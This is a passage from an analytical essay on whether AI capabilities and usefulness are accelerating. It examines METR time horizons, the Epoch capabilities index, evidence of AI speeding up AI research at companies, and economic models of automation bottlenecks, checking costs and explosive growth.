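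The companies' own figures show AI doing a large and growing share of the rest. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents working alone on the company's research tasks. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 per cent at launching them. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median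 answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff.

These figures are compatible with the failed experiments, because an agent can write most of the code for a project without having the idea behind it. They also imply less acceleration than they might seem to. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the staff moved to the remaining 74 per cent, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 50 per cent it would go twice as fast, and at 90 per cent ten times. Research would go faster still because AI also helps people with the work they still do, but most of the gain from automation comes when little human work is left.

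Some company figures measure only how much people use AI. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's caution that such numbers do not measure research progress.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes closer to doing so. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain between two models released in the same year, but it comes from one task with an easily measured result. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the speed-ups were growing.

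*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR had also judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol did not make fully automated AI research possible. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

### What infinite efficiency would be worth

Even if efficiency grew hyperbolically, usefulness might not. Ord notes that recent models in which A measures efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Suppose a company spends $10 on computing power to have AI check a contract, and the check is worth $100 to it. The company gains $90. If efficiency doubles, the cost falls to $5 and the gain rises to $95. However many more times efficiency doubles, the gain can't exceed $100.

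Cheaper AI would also make new uses worthwhile, so total usefulness could grow much more than the value of one contract check. But Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current designs good at every kind of intellectual work, especially where software cannot score the results. For usefulness to grow hyperbolically, self-improvement would have to open up valuable new kinds of work at an ever-faster rate, and the wider economy would have to use the results just as quickly.

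## Whether measured capabilities are accelerating

If AI progress were already accelerating, test results from the past few years should show it. Two measures, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, cover enough models to check this.

### How METR and Epoch AI measure capability

METR starts by timing people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

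p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). If β is 1, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours has an 80 per cent horizon of two hours.

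The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people. A task also has to be a single piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

METR tests each model inside a scaffold, so its curve measures systems rather than models alone. When METR moved the same tasks to different testing software, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of that was noise, but METR thinks the scaffold affected o3.

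The Epoch index combines many benchmarks into one scale. There were 37 of them when Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, described it. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, using the equation

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27 per cent, and a model two units above it scores 88 per cent. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are on the Fahrenheit scale. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then rescaled the index so that GPT-5 scored 150.

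OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 166, Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At that rate, the 16-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra implies that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about nine times as long as GPT-5's.

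Timothy Lee (2026) reports METR's measurements in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-4 could complete tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 tasks of 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours in February 2026. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Naam estimates that the same model can complete tasks of about 4 hours 80 per cent of the time.

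The tests had become too easy to measure Opus 4.6 precisely. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revised set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR estimated the human completion time for 26 of those 31 rather than measuring it. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Because so few tasks were beyond the model's reach, METR could say only that the model's time horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours.

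### Signs of acceleration

The case for acceleration begins with METR's doubling times, which get shorter as the starting date gets later.

| Models released from | Doubling time on the original tasks (days) | Doubling time on the revised tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The revised figure for 2019 uses the original estimates for the oldest models. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent pace between these, at about tenfold a year, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

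The table also shows how much the trend depends on the tasks. Changing them cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures, repeatedly hiding the later results and checking how well each curve predicted them. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a set of mathematics tests. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the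 others.

A straight line on the logarithm of the horizon means exponential growth in the horizon itself, so the best-supported description is a switch from one exponential to a faster one. Several curves that keep bending upwards fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, but Epoch AI fitted it to the logarithm of the horizon, which makes it far more explosive than an ordinary hyperbola in the horizon. METR compared an ordinary hyperbola with an exponential on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better.

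The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on such conditions, which may explain the difference. However, the data covered only about a year before reasoning models.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suspects that much of the recent gain came from better scaffolds, such as code interpreters, checking steps and harnesses, rather than from larger models. If so, some of the acceleration is temporary and occurs only while people adopt those scaffolds. He also objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar, although METR finds very similar trends at 80 per cent.

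The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks studying company data, including results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

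The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of the acceleration with increased spending and other inputs. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

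Results from public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks internal results from unreleased models rule that out. Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, saying that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

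Whether that condition holds is disputed. METR compared one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it and found a single increase. Under Naam's rule, doubling the pace on the index would halve the horizon's doubling time. If the pace then stayed constant, the horizon would grow exponentially again, whereas Cotra's extrapolation depends on the rate continuing to rise.

### A plateau in the same data

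Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, saw a slowdown in METR's horizons. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that steepens until a turning point and then levels off, and put the turning point at 6 June 2025, months before they wrote. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so comparing errors in minutes favours the sigmoid. It also gives the few models with the longest horizons most of the influence on the result.

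Results from later models contradict this curve. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August, so a curve that turned between them should level off at roughly three to four and a half hours. Ge and his co-authors used data that ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December, had a horizon of 289 minutes, slightly above that range. On the revised tasks, o3 and GPT-5 have longer horizons, which would raise the ceiling to between four and seven hours. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview easily exceeded that range.

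Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that has held up better, in which a system's capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying model and one for reasoning. In this model, the first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. METR's tasks can't be used to test this prediction, because the leading models had reached the 16-hour limit by May. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is evidence against a plateau, but METR measured it on a different scale.

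This second model applies to systems built from several parts. Ge and colleagues proved that if capability is the product of S-curves, one for each technology, that begin to flatten one after another, it first grows exponentially, then more slowly as each technology matures, and finally levels off. On this account, steady exponential growth depends on new breakthroughs to replace those that have run out. Breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but a curve fitted to past results does not guarantee that they will continue.

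METR objects to sigmoids because their early part looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously. The failure of the first curve supports this objection. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible, and mainly wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are.

### Exponential or hyperbolic

Attempts to find a hyperbola are just as fragile. Between a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR's estimate of the horizon rose from 3.6 minutes to 719, which is 7.6 doublings in 27 months. An exponential through these two points doubles every 108 days. In the superexponential case behind *AI 2027*, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. A curve of that kind through the same two points has a doubling time of 149 days at the start and about 74 days at the end. The table compares the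 two curves with METR's estimates for models released in between, all in minutes.

| Model | Exponential | Shrinking doubling times | METR's estimate (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 77 | 46 | 60 (32–106) |
| o3, April 2025 | 107 | 64 | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 222 | 146 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 449 | 362 | 320 (170–729) |

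The exponential fits somewhat better, mostly because of o3, whose interval excludes the accelerating curve. The other three intervals contain both predictions. The comparison also depends heavily on the last point, Opus 4.6. If its true horizon were 66 hours, the top of its interval, the accelerating curve would fit better. That interval, from 5 to 66 hours, covers more than three and a half doublings, or nearly 11 months of progress at METR's fastest estimated pace.

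An upward bend in METR's trend can show that the pace has changed, but METR would need much longer tasks to find out whether doubling times keep shrinking.

### The choice of scale

Even with perfect measurements, whether capabilities appear to accelerate would depend on the units. METR's time horizon has grown at an accelerating rate, while the Epoch index's rise is much closer to linear. In *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that the two show essentially the same progress on different scales.

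METR gives every model nearly the same tasks, so a model's time horizon depends mostly on the share of them it solves. Lewis found that each extra 6 percentage points of raw score roughly doubles the time horizon. If a developer's models gained 6 points every four months, their scores would rise linearly while their time horizons grew exponentially, from one hour to roughly two, four and eight.

Lewis suggests that the trend in METR's results is exponential because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. Someone who knows the multiplication table answers at once, while a child has to work the answer out. A mathematics student may need an afternoon for a problem that would take a beginner months of study. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. The measured length of a task therefore depends on whom METR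 times, and the exponential trend may have more to do with people than with AI.

Lewis compares two versions of one model to show what follows if capability is proportional to the horizon. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. (METR gave 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in January; the figure is presumably lower now because METR corrected a curve-fitting error in March.) On that assumption, the 426-minute gain would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, although the raw score rose by about 8 percentage points.

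The example depends partly on a noisy measurement. At 80 per cent success, the same step is only about 40 per cent as large as all earlier progress. But the problem recurs with better-measured models, since the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all the progress before it.

Lewis's argument relies on the intuition that one update can't have been so large, and that intuition may be wrong. The argument also doesn't show that raw score is the right scale, because a benchmark's last few points may be worth far more or far less than its first few. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) argues more generally that the slopes and bends in these graphs mean little unless the scores have natural units.

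### New tests and the 2024 upturn

Lewis also questions whether the bend in 2024 reflects a change in AI. METR's task set combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and progress appears to speed up at about the score where models have completed the short tasks. Small gains in reliability matter more in tasks with many steps, so steady progress would produce a steeper line once models reached the longer tasks.

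One odd result supports this. Opus 4.6 failed a few of the short tasks, and changing those failures to successes lowers its estimated time horizon by about a quarter. METR fits a single curve to short and long tasks, and the extra successes make the curve drop more steeply, so it crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

Something similar may have happened to the Epoch index. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Lewis calculates that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones do. If so, the two measures share a distortion instead of confirming each other. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, shows no bend, as this explanation predicts.

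Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and Epoch AI's explanation of the WeirdML result is just as plausible. A shift towards reasoning tests is not necessarily misleading if difficult and valuable work also requires more reasoning. The change in 2024 could explain only one bend, so the further speed-up at Anthropic needs a separate explanation if it is also an artefact.

### Infinity on one scale

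In Ord's example, chess programs improve linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of winning. Switching between these scales can turn an exponential into a straight line, but it can't remove a singularity. If the odds went to infinity at some date, the rating would too, because it depends on the logarithm of the odds, which also grows without bound.

A quantity that has a maximum on one scale can go to infinity on another. Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which is how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. When the error rate falls to zero, accuracy reaches 100 per cent, but the mean time between failures goes to infinity, as does the length of the uncorrected chains described earlier. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the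 black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates.

Ord thinks METR's horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on METR's kind of task at any length. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Ord also doubts that a horizon going to infinity would lead to rapidly shrinking generation times, because the horizon is a duration rather than a speed. Even truly hyperbolic growth in the horizon would therefore be weak evidence of the feedback that hyperbolic usefulness requires.

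### Paying for work by the hour

The best defence of METR's scale is that employers pay for labour by the hour. Unlike a benchmark score, time has a true zero, and two hours are twice as long as one. Lewis accepts that being able to do tasks twice as long could reasonably count as being twice as productive.

But the horizon measures the longest job a system can do with a given reliability, not how many hours of work it does. A system with a one-hour horizon can do a thousand hours of paid work if the work comes as a thousand one-hour jobs. How much a longer horizon adds depends on how much work comes in longer jobs. Suppose a company's paid hours were spread evenly among jobs of one to two hours, two to four, four to eight, and so on. Each doubling of the horizon would then bring the same number of extra hours within reach, so exponential growth in the horizon would give only linear growth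 in the work AI could do.

The horizon also assumes a worker with little background. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end. Most jobs involve other people and goals that software can't score. Lewis notes that as horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of programmers gave results from a 20 per cent loss of productivity to a 20 per cent gain. He also thinks AI transformed programming without any visible bend in the horizon at that point. If he is right, either usefulness or the measured trend can change sharply without a matching change in the other.

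## How capability turns into usefulness

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and AI takes over the parts that fill eight of them. If it does those parts 30 times as fast, they take 16 minutes. The other two hours remain, so the whole job goes 4.4 times as fast. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the job would still take two hours, so it could go at most five times as fast.

If the AI's speed follows the hyperbola in the table of growth curves, which reaches infinity in year four, the time the job takes falls by two hours each year, from ten hours at the start to two in year four. The job's speed also follows a hyperbola over those four years. It doubles in the first two and a half years and again in the next 15 months, on a curve that would reach infinity in year five. But by year four the AI's part of the job takes no time, and from then on the job speeds up only as fast as people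 get faster at the remaining two hours of work. A component could therefore reach a mathematical singularity while the whole job becomes five times faster, and someone measuring usefulness during those four years would have seen what looked like an explosion.

The share of the job that AI can do matters more here than how fast AI does it. Going from 30 times as fast to infinitely fast raises the gain from 4.4 to 5. Keeping the speed at 30 but having AI do a ninth hour of the job raises it to 7.7. So a scaffold that lets a model do one more part of a job can increase the gain more than a far better model that does the same parts.

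### How easily AI can replace other inputs

The ten-hour job needs every part in a fixed amount. Real work is often more flexible, since a company with cheap analysis might order more of it and hold fewer meetings. Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when one input can more easily replace another. If X is the AI input, L is the human input and both have equal weight, output is

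Y = (½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

This is the constant-elasticity production function. When σ is 0.5, it simplifies to Y = 2XL/(X + L). With both inputs starting at 1, doubling the AI input raises output by a third, and a tenfold rise gives 1.8 times the output. No increase in AI gives more than twice the output. The table shows how much depends on the elasticity. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes Y = √(XL).)

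| Elasticity | AI input × 2 | AI input × 10 | AI input × 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30 | none |

The rows barely differ for a doubling, so we can learn little about which one applies from experience with modest amounts of AI. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. A review of earlier research put the average elasticity between machines and labour at 0.3, and two recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits because the estimates include the flexibility that companies gain by automating more tasks.

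They also look at what happened when computing became abundant. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti use the same formula to calculate how much output would rise if one part of the economy became infinitely productive. Output would be multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is that part's share of income and σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3 and by about 2 per cent at 0.5. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a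 third of the economy, would raise output by just under a fifth at 0.3 and by half at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75.

These figures are probably too low even if the elasticities are right, because the calculation holds everything else constant. It leaves out what the displaced workers would go on to produce and what people would build with the extra output.

### The cost of checking

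Checking the AI's work is often the part of a job that AI can't take over. Consider a task that takes 60 minutes by hand. AI drafts it instantly, a person takes 15 minutes to check the draft, and if the draft is wrong the person does the task by hand. If the AI is right 50 per cent of the time, the task takes 45 minutes on average, a saving of a quarter. At 25 per cent, using the AI saves no time. At 90 per cent, the task takes 21 minutes on average, which is 2.9 times as fast as doing it by hand. Even with a perfect AI, the work can be at most four times as fast if a person still spends 15 minutes checking.

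That limit disappears once people can stop checking. When they should stop depends on how long an unnoticed mistake takes to fix, which the table assumes is 40 hours.

| Reliability | Average minutes if a person checks | Average minutes if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 1,200 |
| 90% | 21 | 240 |
| 99% | 15.6 | 24 |
| 99.9% | 15.1 | 2.4 |
| 99.99% | 15 | 0.24 |

Checking is the better choice until reliability reaches about 99.4 per cent. Each row after the first two cuts the error rate to a tenth, but usefulness rises very unevenly. Going from 90 to 99 per cent makes the work about a third faster. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes it more than six times faster, because people stop checking, and the next step makes it ten times faster again. Steady progress in reliability therefore makes usefulness grow slowly and then surge, so a forecast extrapolated from the slow period would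 be far too low.

The surge comes later where mistakes are worse. If an unnoticed mistake wastes 4,000 hours, people should keep checking until the AI is right 99.994 per cent of the time. A law or contract that requires a human signature could delay the surge indefinitely.

Combining components can help before then. If a test suite did most of the checking and left the person with five minutes of it, the maximum speedup would rise from fourfold to twelvefold. That is a large gain, but the speedup would still have a fixed limit.

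### Why automation can arrive in lumps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to jobs with several steps. In its model, a person whose AI draft fails asks for another one. If checking takes 15 minutes and each draft succeeds half the time, the task takes 30 minutes on average, compared with 45 when the person redoes failures by hand. As with the repeated attempts described earlier, the saving shrinks if the AI keeps making the same mistake.

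The AI can also do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the end result. One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps, the data scientist has to check only the report. Checking takes the same effort however many steps come before it, although a longer chain is more likely to fail.

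This can make AI worth using on a whole job before it is worth using on any part of it. Suppose a job has three steps that each take 20 minutes by hand, and a check takes 15 minutes whether it covers one step or all three. At 65 per cent reliability per step, using AI on a single step takes 23 minutes on average, which is slower than doing it by hand. But using AI for all three steps in one chain takes about 55 minutes, against 60 by hand. At 60 per cent reliability, doing everything by hand is still quickest, so a five-point improvement moves the whole job from people to AI. The time saved grows from about 5 minutes at 65 per cent reliability to nearly 40 minutes at 90 per cent.

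Demirer and colleagues found patterns in American occupations that fit the model. The steps people hand to AI tend to be adjacent. Where suitable steps are scattered through a job, AI does fewer of them. Among similar steps, AI is more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also does. The evidence is indirect, partly because a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation.

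Quality matters as well as time. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that nobody wants a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Michael Kremer introduced it in 1993. The model multiplies the quality of every task together to get the quality of the product, so ten tasks at 90 per cent each give 35 per cent. Perfecting one task adds 4 percentage points, but perfecting the last one, when the other nine are already perfect, adds 10.

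Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker who hands one task to AI has more time to do the others well. This makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so pay can rise. It also means companies may have to automate several tasks together to profit, so adoption can come in jumps even when AI improves smoothly.

### Slow adoption

Companies rarely reorganise jobs as soon as doing so would be profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect its effects to spread at the pace at which people, organisations and laws can change. Electric motors are often cited as a precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, once they had redesigned their factories around many small motors.

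*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) tries to quantify the obstacles, which include checking, legal liability and fitting AI into existing systems. It assumes that AI could technically do 60 per cent of tasks and that companies would eventually use it for 80 per cent of those, so AI would do 48 per cent of all tasks. In the simple job at the start of this section, that would limit the gain to a factor of 1.9. Better AI could raise both of the assumed percentages.

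A delay in adoption would not by itself prevent hyperbolic growth in usefulness. If people always used AI at the level it had reached ten years earlier, hyperbolic growth in capability would produce the same growth in usefulness ten years later. Ruling this out requires a limit on how fast adoption can grow. If organisations could at most double the work they gave to AI each year, usefulness could grow no faster than exponentially, however fast capability grew.

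Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest as a claim about such a maximum. The best reply, from Alexander, is that capable AI could do much of the adapting itself. New companies designed around AI could also grow without waiting for older ones to reorganise. Neither would help where the delay comes from a regulator or from customers who want to deal with a person.

### Weak links in the economy

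Growth economists apply the same reasoning to whole countries. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services, where productivity grows slowly, take up more of it. Overall growth then increasingly depends on the slow industries.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models this effect with an elasticity below 1. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. If that fraction is 1 per cent and the elasticity is 0.5, growth settles at 2 per cent a year. Machines eventually do almost all tasks, but growth remains exponential because a fixed number of workers concentrates on a shrinking set of tasks that are still essential. In one simulation, only about a third of all income goes to machines even as their share of tasks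 approaches 100 per cent. But if automation is fast enough compared with investment, their share of income can also approach 100 per cent, and human tasks stop limiting growth.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for more tasks. The estimate is fragile, however, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated and when. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but this minimum falls to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT's answers implied.

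A further simulation uses a model in which automation also speeds up research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates for decades but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be without the acceleration.

The best-known economic case for slow growth also includes a faster scenario with hyperbolic growth, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. A simplified version of this scenario, the equation dA/dt = kA^r with r = 2.06, reaches infinity in about 23 years. The full model takes about 40 because the weak links must be removed first.

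Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains the wait intuitively. Computers invert matrices very fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, and growth won't accelerate much until machines make the vast majority of these decisions. Bayesian Investor disputes the timing in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), citing growth of 13 per cent by 2040 for the fast scenario, presumably from a later version of the work, and predicting at least 30 per cent because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti expect. Much of this disagreement is about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, and the history of tractors and computers can't settle that.

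### The case for explosive growth

Other economists and forecasters think AI could remove the weak links altogether. Jones and Tonetti name Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2020), Tom Davidson (2021), and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) among those who have raised the possibility of explosive growth. The argument is that growth is limited today because a country can use its income to build more machines but not more workers, and each additional machine adds less when there are too few people to run it. If AI and robots could do every task, including the bottlenecks, this limit would disappear, and twice as many machines would produce twice as much.

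Reinvestment makes the growth rate rise with the level of technology. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $40 of output a year, and their owners reinvest a fifth of it, or $8. If $5 worth of machines wears out each year, the stock grows by 3 per cent. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, the owners reinvest $16 and the stock grows by 11 per cent. After another doubling, it grows by 27 per cent. A scaffold's one-time gain lacks this link between the level of technology and the growth rate.

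If technology improves at a steady rate, this growth is superexponential but not hyperbolic. Aghion and colleagues call it a Type I growth explosion. A Type II explosion, which ends in a singularity, can occur if machines also do the research. More output then funds more research, which makes every machine more productive and raises output further. A new design has to be invented only once, however many machines use it, so doubling the stock of machines can more than double output. This feedback still has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas and Trammell's limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

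Explosive growth would not require full automation if tasks could substitute for one another more easily. With an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, Aghion and colleagues show that a singularity is possible when machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research, as long as new ideas raise output enough. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model of this kind, in which automating 8 per cent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate and automating 13 per cent makes growth explosive. The article acknowledges that the threshold is low because the model assumes away bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, huge numbers of AI workers would add less and less to output, and the growth they caused would trail off. Davidson and colleagues answer that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

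Growth has accelerated before, most obviously with the Industrial Revolution, so the steady rates of the past century need not continue. But the argument for hyperbolic growth depends on much more than a very capable language model. It also requires robots to mine the ore, build the factories and repair one another, and owners to keep reinvesting. A system that did all office work perfectly would still leave most of these tasks to people.

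### How fast the last human tasks disappear

Most of the dispute is therefore about how fast the share of tasks that AI can't do falls to zero. In the simple job, if AI does its part instantly and people do a fraction h of the original work, the job gets done 1/h times as fast. The table shows three paths for h, each starting at 20 per cent.

| Years | Human share halves every year | Human share falls by 5 points a year | Human share approaches a floor of 5% |
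|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 80 | no limit | 17 |

As with error rates in long chains of steps, growth is exponential if the remaining share of work halves at regular intervals, and hyperbolic if it falls by a fixed amount each time. If the share stays above 5 per cent, the gain stays below twentyfold. The hyperbolic path is the slowest of the three for the first two years, so early gains, whether rapid or disappointing, don't show which path AI is on.

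Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures. In the first, machines eventually do every task. In the second, the human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero. In the third, 3 per cent of tasks always need people. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in the three futures is indistinguishable for 75 years. After that, it explodes in the first and slows down in the third.

The share of tasks that machines do may not alone determine whether growth is explosive. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which machines learn from the data that production generates. The share of tasks that people do eventually falls as a power of time, which is slower than any constant percentage decline. Growth can still be explosive once the economy reinvests its output in more machines. Improvement at the tasks machines already do, along with reinvestment,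 can thus make up for slow progress on the last tasks.

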